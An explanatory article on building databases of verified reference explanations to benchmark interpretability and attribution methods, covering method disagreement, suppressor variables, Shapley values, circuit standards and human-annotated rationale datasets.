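# Databases of verified explanations as a test of interpretability methods

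## The proposal and the problem it answers

Interpretability is the study of how and why AI models compute their outputs. Modern models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so their developers can inspect every number inside a model and still not know what the numbers mean. Researchers have developed many interpretability methods, each of which produces a claim about how or why a model computes an output. These claims are harder to check than to produce, because usually nobody knows the true reason for the output. One proposed solution is a database of verified explanations, a curated collection of cases whose correct explanations are already known. Researchers could use it to score any method.

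### Two explanations of one decision

Suppose a bank's classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, rejects a loan application. An analyst runs two attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to the decision. In the first explanation, a past bankruptcy counted towards rejection, but in the second it counted against rejection. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 practitioners for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One of them, a data scientist, described this case and said the prediction deserved trust under the first explanation but not under the second. Of the 25, 21 had often run into some form of disagreement between methods.

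Krishna and colleagues also measured the disagreement. They trained a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each (such as age and number of prior crimes) and a label for high or low risk of reoffending. They then explained its predictions with six attribution methods. Two of these, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input many times and record how the output changes. The other four start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings correlated negatively for multiple defendants.

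Methods can disagree like this even when each is computed correctly. Suppose a model's score is 3a + 0.5b, and an input has a = 1 and b = 20. The plain gradient is 3 for a and 0.5 for b, so it ranks a first. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 3 for a and 10 for b, so it ranks b first. On the COMPAS network, these two methods were one of the pairs that consistently disagreed.

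The analyst at the bank still has to choose an explanation. In a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. Choosing the explanation that looks right is no safer. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2018 experiment on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. The maps could still look convincing after the experimenters had randomised the model's internal numbers and so destroyed whatever it had learned. Méloux and colleagues also fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random internal numbers, and standard analyses still found apparently significant traces of whether a review was positive.

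A correct explanation can also look wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that some image models recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. A small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, where a person would add and carry. An analyst who judged by common sense would have rejected the correct explanation in both cases.

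Agreement between methods is not a much better guide. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of it, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed just as consistently, so an analyst who trusted agreement would find support for either pair. Developers can even train a model so that its explanations agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanations as something to adjust during training.

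For predictions, a labelled test set settles this kind of dispute. People can look at a photograph, record that it shows a cat, and check a model's answer against that label. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* attributes the difficulty of doing the same for explanations to a general lack of ground truth, meaning the facts about the model's computation. People can't find the correct explanation by looking at the photograph, because it depends on what the particular model learned. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that this may be a shortcut no person would think of.

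Researchers have tried to make do with indirect measures of explanation quality. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 such measures in 41 families. They also cite several studies that tested the measures and found many popular ones unreliable and unstable across experimental settings. They attribute this to the lack of an external reference, without which a measure can only assess the internal properties of an explanation.

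### Basic terms

A toy network that scores loan applicants on income and debt illustrates the difference between weights and activations. Unit A computes 2 × income, unit B computes 3 × debt, and the output is A − B, with a positive score meaning approval. The multipliers 2 and 3 are weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every applicant. An applicant with income 4 and debt 2 produces A = 8 and B = 6. These values are activations, which change with the input. The score is 2, so the applicant is approved.

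An attribution gives each input feature or internal component a score meant to measure how much it contributed to an output. One common method, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write as f(x) − f(x \ S), subtracts the output for input x with part S removed from the output for the full input. Setting income to zero lowers the toy score from 2 to −6, so income's attribution is 2 − (−6) = 8. Setting debt to zero raises the toy score from 2 to 8, so debt's attribution is 2 − 8 = −6.

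Ablation means removing or neutralising a feature or component to see what changes. For instance, setting unit B to zero raises the score to 8. But zero may not be neutral. Arora (2023) observes in *The Hittite problem* that nobody knows what a zero activation means inside a model, which may represent "no information" by some other number. If every applicant in the training data had debts, B was never 0 during training, and the output at B = 0 may have little relevance to how the model normally works.

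Activation patching avoids made-up values by replacing a component's value with the one it takes on another input. A second applicant with income 4 and debt 3 gives B = 9 and a score of −1, a refusal. If the analyst copies that 9 into unit B while the network processes the first applicant, the first applicant's score becomes 8 − 9 = −1 and the approval turns into a refusal. Unit B therefore carries the information that leads the network to decide the two cases differently.

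A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. In the toy network, the path from debt through B to the score is a circuit for refusing indebted applicants. Circuits in large networks are harder to identify. Méloux and colleagues describe a "hydra effect", in which a behaviour survived after researchers ablated components that had tested as important, because other pathways did the same job.

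Language models can also produce explanations in words. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For 17 × 6, the model might write that 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, and the total is 102. This text does not establish that the model's internal computation followed those steps. The model could have memorized the answer during training or copied it from a hint in the question.

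This is the difference between faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. "Refused because of high debt" is a plausible reason at any bank. It is faithful for the toy network, but it would be false, though equally plausible, for a network that had learned to base its decisions on postcode.

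### The form of the proposal

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing whether the description is correct. A database of verified explanations would help with the last step. Each entry would hold a model, an input or a behaviour of that model, a reference explanation (the explanation recorded as correct), and the evidence for it. The evidence is needed because the reference explanation is itself a claim, and how much confidence it deserves depends on whether somebody built the model by hand, planted the decisive feature in the training data, or inferred the mechanism from experiments.

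To use an entry, a tester runs a method on the model and the input without seeing the reference explanation, because a researcher who knows the answer can adjust the settings until the method returns it. The tester then converts the output to the reference's format and scores it against the reference. The score could be the share of features in the right place for a ranking of features, or the overlap between the two sets of components for a circuit. Repeating this over many entries would show where a method fails and how often. Each existing resource covers part of this design.

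In the simplest possible entry, the model adds its inputs. If the inputs are 2, 5, −1 and 4, the output is 10. Each number contributes exactly its own value, so the reference attribution is 2, 5, −1, 4. The removal recipe passes because taking out the 5 lowers the output from 10 to 5, which gives the 5 a score of 5, and the same holds for the other numbers. The plain gradient gives 1, 1, 1, 1, because raising any of the numbers by one raises the sum by one. Its errors are 1, 4, 2 and 3, a total of 10, and the tester can see from them that the gradient ignores the size of the inputs.

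Even here the reference depends on a convention. If "removing" a number meant replacing it with the average of the four, 2.5, the same procedure would return −0.5, 2.5, −3.5 and 1.5. A defender of the gradient could also object that it correctly measures something else, the effect of small changes. Knowing the model therefore determines the correct explanation only once someone has specified what the explanation should describe.

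### An early trial with LIME

Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, put forward an early version of the proposal for neural networks that classify ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Their idea was to generate data from an equation, train a network on the data, and let the equation supply the reference explanation. The smallest of their three datasets has 54 loan cases with three features: job condition x₁, credit score x₂ and ratio of debt payments to income x₃. For applicants with a job the equation is

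8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4,

and a result of 32 or more means acceptance. An applicant with a job of more than three years (x₁ = 5), a fairly good credit score (x₂ = 2) and modest debts (x₃ = 1) gets 72 + 24 − 1 + 4 = 99. The network they trained on the 54 cases classified all of them correctly.

Amiri and colleagues tested LIME. To explain one case, LIME creates altered copies of it, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a straight-line formula to a set number of the closest copies. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. An equation with squares and cubes has no such coefficients to compare, so they fitted the same kind of formula to real cases from the dataset instead of altered copies. The reference explanation is therefore partly a product of the method being tested, and the comparison mostly measures whether LIME's altered copies resemble real cases.

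They scored the result in two main ways over 100 runs. Closeness is one minus the distance between the two sets of coefficients, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The stricter score is the share of explanations that rank all the features correctly by importance. The last column below shows the share that random shuffling would get right, calculated with simple arithmetic.

| Dataset | Features | Closeness | All in right order | Random shuffling |
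|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 3 | 0.47 | 0.179 | 0.167 |
| Travel time | 4 | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 0.042 |
| Travel distance | 5 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

LIME ordered the features hardly better than chance on the loan data and far worse than chance on the travel-time data. The second result suggests a systematic mismatch between LIME's output and the reference rather than noise. LIME's closeness on the travel-time data was still high, so a reader who saw only the closeness column would think much better of LIME.

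The trial also exposed a fault in the reference explanations. When LIME used only 5 altered copies per case, closeness on the loan data rose to 0.60, against 0.47 with 25 copies and 0.41 with 50, although more copies ought to give a better fit. Amiri and colleagues found that the reference fit had often failed with so few copies, leaving coefficients of zero in 18, 23 and 27 of the 54 cases for the three features. Distances to zero tend to be short, so the failed fits raised LIME's score. They caught this because the dataset was small enough to read case by case. They also concede that the approach needs an equation for every class and a separate alignment with every method, and may be far from fully automatic.

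### The microprocessor test

Addition and the loan equation can be used to test claims about inputs. The best-known argument for testing claims about internal components in the same way comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the standard tools of brain research to analyse the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the flow of instructions. Jonas and Kording could perform any experiment they wanted on a reconstruction of its 3,510 transistors, which was accurate enough to run the original games. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

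In one ablation experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two in 200, and stopped exactly one in 186. The chip's transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a given game happens to need some of them in order to start. A neuroscientist with only these results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

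Other tools gave similarly attractive results. The activity of a few transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those that Jonas and Kording picked out is directly connected with it. A statistical test of how regions of the chip influence each other correctly found that the registers (small stores of working data) affect the accumulator, where results collect, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. If the test had been run on a brain, nobody could have known that the first result was right and the second was wrong. Jonas and Kording concluded that the tools had found real structure without describing how the chip processes information, and urged scientists to validate such methods on complex systems with a known ground truth.

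Jonas and Kording set no numerical score for understanding, so their verdict rests on judgement. Another objection is that a chip designed by a small team is a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. They accept the differences but see little reason to think the tools would do better on brains, since the chip is smaller, has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time. They also admit that the experiments could have been fairer to the tools, because the three games exercise many of the chip's functions at once. Disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation might have shown much more. A fair test therefore needs a well-chosen behaviour as well as a known mechanism. For neural networks, researchers have since begun to build models whose mechanism they specify in advance.

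## What a correct explanation would have to state

A researcher who built a model by hand knows its mechanism completely, but still has to decide what to record as the reference explanation. It could list the features that determine the label in the data, or the features the model uses to predict the label. Suppose income and savings both affect whether people repay their loans, but a model has learned to predict repayment from income alone. Savings would then belong in the first kind of explanation but not the second.

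Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of ground truth and use the model's behaviour in their own framework, so a method passes if it correctly identifies a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) instead take the reference explanations in *EXACT* from the process that generated the data. They concede that a model might use only some of the features in these explanations and be just as accurate.

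### Suppressor variables

The two kinds of truth conflict most sharply over suppressor variables. These features have no statistical association with the label, but they improve predictions when a model combines them with other features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. The label z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ gets z + η − η = z, so it is always right. The table below lists the possible cases if the noise is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability.

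| Label z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Each value of x₂ occurs once with each label, so x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. But the model still needs x₂, because setting it to zero reduces the output to x₁, which has the wrong sign in two of the six cases.

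Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, say that suppressors are common in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by using age to correct the reading.

Haufe and colleagues argue that methods shouldn't mark such features as important. They propose a requirement, the statistical association property, that any feature a method gives non-zero importance must be statistically associated with the label. Their reason is that people can misinterpret importance scores for features that aren't. A doctor who learns that age was important to the model might wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor, or wrongly distrust the model because she knows it isn't one. Similarly, a high importance score for a protected attribute such as sex doesn't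 show whether a hiring model is discriminating or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from some other feature.

Most popular methods fail this requirement. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for what each method returns on a slightly more general version of the example. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the common versions of SHAP all gave the suppressor non-zero importance whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. For x₁ − x₂ the gradient is (1, −1), so both features look equally important. If x₂ recorded the noise at a third of its size, the model would have to compute x₁ − 3x₂, and the suppressor would look more important than the informative feature.

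A few approaches did give the suppressor exactly zero, and they all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the table, the output equals z, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so Pattern returns (1, 0).

The opposing view is that x₂ is important because the output depends on it. An engineer who maintains the system would want to know this, because if the instrument that records x₂ broke and returned zero, a third of the predictions would be wrong. The engineer could not have learned of this risk from the explanation (1, 0). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a requirement called sensitivity, under which any feature that changes the prediction must receive a non-zero attribution. No method can satisfy both sensitivity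 and the statistical association property on x₁ − x₂.

Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all in a case like this. When the noise changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and their effects on the output cancel, so the output is statistically independent of x₂. This holds as long as the two features carry the same noise, but it fails when an instrument breaks. The disagreement is partly about whether the changes that matter are those that occur in the data or those that somebody makes to one feature while holding the other fixed.

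The correct explanation also depends partly on what "important" means. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, in order to drop the rest. They contrast this with a regulator who wants to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions and a physician who wants to rule out features with no biological relevance. They hold that no single explanation can serve all three. A database entry for x₁ − x₂ would therefore need at least two reference explanations, such as (1, 0) for the data and (1, −1) for the model, each stored with the question it answers.

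Even this works only when the suppressor is completely uncorrelated with the label, which Wilming and colleagues note is unlikely for real suppressors. If x₂ contains even a small part of the signal, the reference explanation should give it a nonzero number, but it's unclear which. An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also says that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between applications.

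### Several attributions for one function

Requiring an explanation to be true of the model still doesn't determine what it should state. Suppose a bank's model computes x₁ OR x₂, so it outputs 1 and flags an applicant who has missed a payment (x₁ = 1), gone bankrupt (x₂ = 1), or both. One applicant has done both, so the output is 1. The baseline, which defines a feature's absence, is 0 for both features. How much did each feature contribute to the output?

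One way to answer is to remove one feature at a time. Without the missed payment, the bankruptcy still triggers the flag, so the output stays at 1 and the missed payment gets 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of the bankruptcy, so the attribution is (0, 0). Another way is to start from the baseline and add one feature at a time. Either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so the attribution is (1, 1). *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a finance paper, gives the same example and points out that the second procedure over-allocates, because the attributions sum to 2 when the output rose by only 1.

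Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order in which the features could be added. They come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley in game theory, where they divide the gains of a coalition among its members. For M features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of features added before i in a given order, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The function v is called the value function. For the flagged applicant there are two orders. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets 1, and the bankruptcy then adds nothing and gets 0. If the bankruptcy comes first, the scores are reversed. The averages are (½, ½), which add up to the actual change in the output.

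Shapley values have this property for any function, and they are the unique solution to a well-known set of fairness conditions. But they discard information, as the same calculation shows for AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and XOR, which is 1 only if exactly one input is 1.

| Function (both inputs 1, baseline 0) | Output | Removing one | Adding one | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
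| OR | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| AND | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| XOR | 0 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

OR and AND have the same Shapley values, so a database that recorded only these values would score an analyst who confused the two as fully correct. For XOR, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so each feature averages zero even though changing either one flips the output. *Null importance* (2026) states that, in general, contributions to different coalitions can cancel, so a Shapley value of zero doesn't imply that a feature contributes nothing.

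Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 methods that work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise the results. The three right-hand columns of the table show three ways to summarise the results. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculate their reference explanations by removing one part at a time, so their formula would give (0, 0) for the flagged applicant. They would mark a method wrong if it returned (½, ½) and right if it reported that neither the missed payment nor the bankruptcy mattered.

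How a method removes a feature matters just as much. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version replaces the removed features with values drawn independently of the remaining ones. The observational version predicts the removed features from the remaining ones, so it accounts for correlations in the data.

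The first row of the suppressor table, where x₁ = −1, x₂ = −2 and the output is 1, shows how the interventional and observational values can differ without an arithmetic mistake in either. For a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from its average. Both averages are 0, so the attribution is (−1, 2), and the suppressor gets the larger score. In the observational version, x₂ = −2 alone gives an expected output of 0, because it occurs equally often with both labels. The same is true of x₁ = −1. Together they give 1, so whichever feature is added second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives (½, ½).

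Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the application. They tested this in two settings. In the first, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They then let each applicant change up to ten features to their average values, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weak evidence, because the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is exactly the effect of moving that feature to its average.

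The second test is more informative because the correct answer was set independently of the methods. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The model had kept only some genes from each correlated group, and the observational version gave some of the credit to the others.

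This doesn't make observational values a reliable guide to the data in general, since they gave half the credit to a suppressor in the calculation above. They can also assign importance to a feature that isn't an input to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. Observational values still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with those four features. This is an error as a description of the model, but an auditor who is worried that a model has found substitutes for a forbidden feature might want this result.

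Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution depends on assumptions, and that asking which of two attributions is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. They want researchers to report choices such as the baseline and the value function together with the scores. A database could likewise record these choices with each reference explanation. It could also store the function being explained and let the tester calculate the reference explanation under whatever convention a method adopts.

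That would be a good test of whether a method calculates what it claims to, but it would not test whether the calculation answers anyone's question. Haufe and colleagues complain of circularity because the inventors of LIME never defined which features it would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. Somebody has to choose the question before looking at the methods, because if the database adopted each method's own definition, every exact method would pass, including one that returned (0, 0) for the flagged applicant.

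### Forms of reference explanation

Scores for input features are only one kind of answer. The toy loan network from the previous section computes its score as 2 × income (unit A) minus 3 × debt (unit B), and it has at least five kinds of correct explanation. The table lists them for the applicant with income 4 and debt 2.

| Form | Example | What a tester can score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
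| Feature scores | Income 8, debt −6 | Distance between two sets of scores | How the features combine |
| Circuit | Debt → unit B → score | Overlap between two sets of components | What each component computes |
| Causal variable | Unit B holds 3 × debt | Whether changing B has the predicted effect | The rest of the network |
| Program | Approve if 2 × income − 3 × debt > 0 | Agreement with the model on new inputs | Where each step takes place |
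| Sentence | "Debt counts against an applicant" | Whether a reader can predict decisions from it | Amounts and thresholds |

Circuits raise the same difficulty as feature scores. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers a component C that computes A OR B from two earlier components. "Noising" replaces one component's value in a normal run with its value from a run on altered input. Noising either A or B alone has no effect, because C still gets the input it needs from the other, so the experiment finds only C. "Denoising" starts from the altered run and restores one component's normal value. Restoring either A or B is now enough, so this experiment finds all three. If C computes A AND B instead, noising finds all three and denoising finds only C. The two experiments correspond to removing and adding one feature at a time.

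The reference circuit depends on the standard it has to meet. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), the smallest circuit that faithfully reproduces a behaviour needs only one of the two connections into an OR gate. A complete circuit has to include both, because a connection left out could still produce the behaviour. A method that returned only one of the gate's two inputs would be right by the first standard but would have missed a component by the second. If an entry listed the components without naming the standard, a method's score against it would be meaningless.

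A causal variable is a quantity that the network computes on the way to its output and holds in an identifiable place. Claims about causal variables are more specific than claims about circuits and easier to refute. Suppose one analyst claims that unit B holds 3 × debt and another claims that it holds debt + 4. Both are right about an applicant with debt 2, where B is 6. For an applicant with debt 5, B should be 15 under the first claim and 9 under the second, so a single measurement can distinguish them. The analysts can then set B to 15 while the network processes the applicant with debt 2 and check whether the score drops to 8 − 15 = −7. If it does, the network uses the quantity as well as holding it.

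Programs are the most complete of the five forms, but matching the network's outputs is a poor test of whether a program describes the mechanism. "Approve if income is more than 1.5 times debt" gives the right decision for every applicant, although no unit in the network holds 1.5 × debt. For a program to describe the mechanism, each of its steps would have to be matched to a component. A tester could then check the steps one at a time, as causal variables.

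Explanations written as sentences are the easiest for people to use but the hardest to score. "Refused because the debt was too high" and "refused because the income was too low for the debt" are both true of any refused applicant in the toy network, so a tester who compares wording needs a rule for deciding when two sentences mean the same thing. The tester could instead ask a reader to predict the model's decisions from the sentence, but then the score also depends on the reader. A vague sentence may also score well if most of the test cases are easy.

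Some forms of explanation can be derived from others. Anyone with the program can calculate feature scores under any convention, but the scores aren't enough to recover the program. For example, scores of 8 for income and −6 for debt would also fit a network that awards 8 points to every income above 3. So when someone has built the model and knows its mechanism, it makes sense to store the program in the database, with each step matched to a component, and derive the other forms from it. For ordinary models, nobody has the full program, so an entry may have to be limited to a single causal variable or a partial circuit. Such an entry can test only methods that make claims of that kind.

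### Defining what a method looks for

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a ground truth for interpretability requires something more basic than any of these forms. A network contains only numbers, which a researcher interprets as, for example, components of a wave, a representation of a car, or an inner optimiser (a part of the network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal). Wentworth argues that the ground truth for a method is a precise definition of whatever the researcher interprets the numbers as, which he calls the thing's "True Name".

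On this account, toy problems have good ground truths because their key concepts already have precise definitions. For example, the explanation of the network that learned modular addition refers to Fourier components, which are defined mathematically, so a researcher can calculate whether the activations match them. There is no comparable definition of a car, let alone of an inner optimiser. Suppose a network solves mazes by looking up moves in a memorised table, and the table contains the same moves a search would have found. Whether this network contains an optimiser depends on how "optimiser" is defined, and inspecting more of its weights won't settle the question.

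People can label photographs of cats without defining a cat, and the labelled photographs are good enough to test a classifier, but testing an explanation of a unit inside a network requires more. A unit that is active for every labelled cat may respond to cats, fur, or the sofas that cats sit on. More varied photographs would rule out some of these possibilities, but a tester would still have to decide which patterns of activity count as representing a cat.

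Another objection is that many useful claims don't need a deep definition. For example, a researcher can show by ablation that a component is necessary for a language model to refuse a request, and the only definition this requires is a rule for recognising refusals in the output. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger for claims about what a component means or what a network is trying to do than for claims about causes. A database could include causal claims straight away, but entries about concepts such as goals or deception would have to state a working definition. A method might fail on those entries only because the definition was poor.

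Several recent papers also call for definitions to come first, though for different reasons. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that there is no consensus on what an explanation is. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. The 11% figure is rough, because the researchers agreed with the language model on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and a 12% error rate is large compared with a result of 11%. Such errors probably don't explain the gap between 77% and 11%, unless they were concentrated in those two questions.

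Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define explanations by their purpose and test them on the people who will use them. They explicitly don't advocate a universal benchmark, because tasks and users differ too much. In one of their examples, a map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found. The map might match the reference explanation perfectly and still not help her decide what to do next. This is a good argument against treating a database score as a measure of usefulness, but a weaker one against the database itself. They agree that faithfulness is necessary in most cases, and a map that highlighted the wrong tissue would usually be worse.

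Haufe and colleagues give benchmarks a larger role, but late in the process they propose. Researchers would first find out what users need to know, then turn those needs into formal problems, and only then design methods, analyse them mathematically and test them on data with known answers. A database that followed this order would be organised by question, with separate sections for, say, detecting discrimination and dropping unused features. A method would get a score in each section but no overall rank.

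Two other papers seem to disagree about whether the answers in such a database would be objective, but their positions are compatible if they apply to different parts of an entry. Méloux and colleagues hold that a network has no single correct explanation, but that finding the best one is an objective problem once researchers have fixed what they want explained and which candidate explanations they will consider. They also want the remaining error and uncertainty reported with each explanation. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth in machine learning is a human construction, shaped by choices that often go unreported. That the toy network multiplies debt by 4 is a fact about the network, but people choose whether to ask about the data or the model, what counts as an absent feature, and how to divide credit between two features that do the same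 job.

If the database recorded these decisions, people could reuse an entry without sharing its author's preferences. The entry for the flagged applicant might give (½, ½) and state that an absent feature counts as 0 and that the credit is averaged over both orders. A lawyer might want to know whether the applicant would have been flagged without the bankruptcy. The lawyer could see from the entry that the scores don't measure this, and could use the stored function to calculate that the applicant would still have been flagged.

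## Explanations annotated by people

The easiest way to obtain a reference explanation is to ask people why they would give a certain answer. Annotators look at a text or an image with its correct label, then mark the words or regions that justify the label or write down a reason. A tester scores an interpretability method by how closely its output matches the annotators' explanations. Because the annotators never look at the model, this works even for ordinary models, whose mechanism nobody knows, but their explanations may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

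### Written reasons and marked words

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) is an early and influential collection. It started from 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Online workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote a reason that used at least half of those words. In one contradiction, the premise has an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis has an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker's reason was that holding a stick involves using one's hands.

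Written reasons are hard to score automatically. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to write reasons and compared them with the workers' using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. The model scored 22.4, almost the same as the 22.5 the workers scored against each other. But when the researchers graded the model's reasons by hand for pairs it had labelled correctly, only 35% of the reasons were correct. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI therefore compare 50 to 100 randomly chosen reasons by hand. Camburu and colleagues also checked 1,000 of the workers' reasons and found an error rate of about 10% overall and 20% for pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis.

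Marked words are easier to score. Suppose an annotator reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", labelled as a positive review, and marks "the acting is superb". A method selects only "is superb". The two selections share 2 words and cover 4 between them, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 2/4 = 0.5. Another common score, F1, combines precision (the share of the method's words that the annotator marked, 2/2) with recall (the share of the annotator's words that the method found, 2/4):

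F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses both scores but counts a selection as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5. The selection in the example would therefore not count as a match, although it includes the decisive word.

ERASER combines seven datasets in one format, including film reviews, reports of clinical trials and part of e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on six of them, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, so the reference explanations are fairly consistent but depend somewhat on who made them. Some of the original annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the label. A method would lose points for finding an equally good passage that they had left unmarked, so DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete annotations for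 several datasets.

### Agreement with people and effect on the model

DeYoung and colleagues also checked whether the words a method ranked highest mattered to the model. They deleted these words and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. The table compares LIME with attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when a network combines them. "Match" measures how highly a method ranked the words that people had marked, with 1 as a perfect score. "Drop" is the fall in probability, averaged over deletions of several sizes.

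| Dataset | Match: attention | Match: LIME | Match: random | Drop: attention | Drop: LIME | Drop: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

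On the common-sense questions, LIME matched the human marks worse than a random ordering did, but deleting the words it picked had three times the effect of deleting random ones. On the clinical trials, attention matched the human marks far better than LIME did, yet deleting the words it picked changed nothing. That model was poor at its task, so it may not have relied on any particular words. LIME did better than attention on both measures for e-SNLI, so the two don't always conflict. Deleting words, like ablation, can also take a model outside its training data. DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

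*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) brings together eight image datasets with about 56,000 images, on subjects from lung scans to airport-style security X-rays. For five of them, the reference explanations are regions that people marked. The other three, which show pets, actions and everyday objects, use the outline of whatever is in the foreground. If a model recognised a dog's breed by its ears, a method that correctly highlighted only the ears would cover little of the outlined area.

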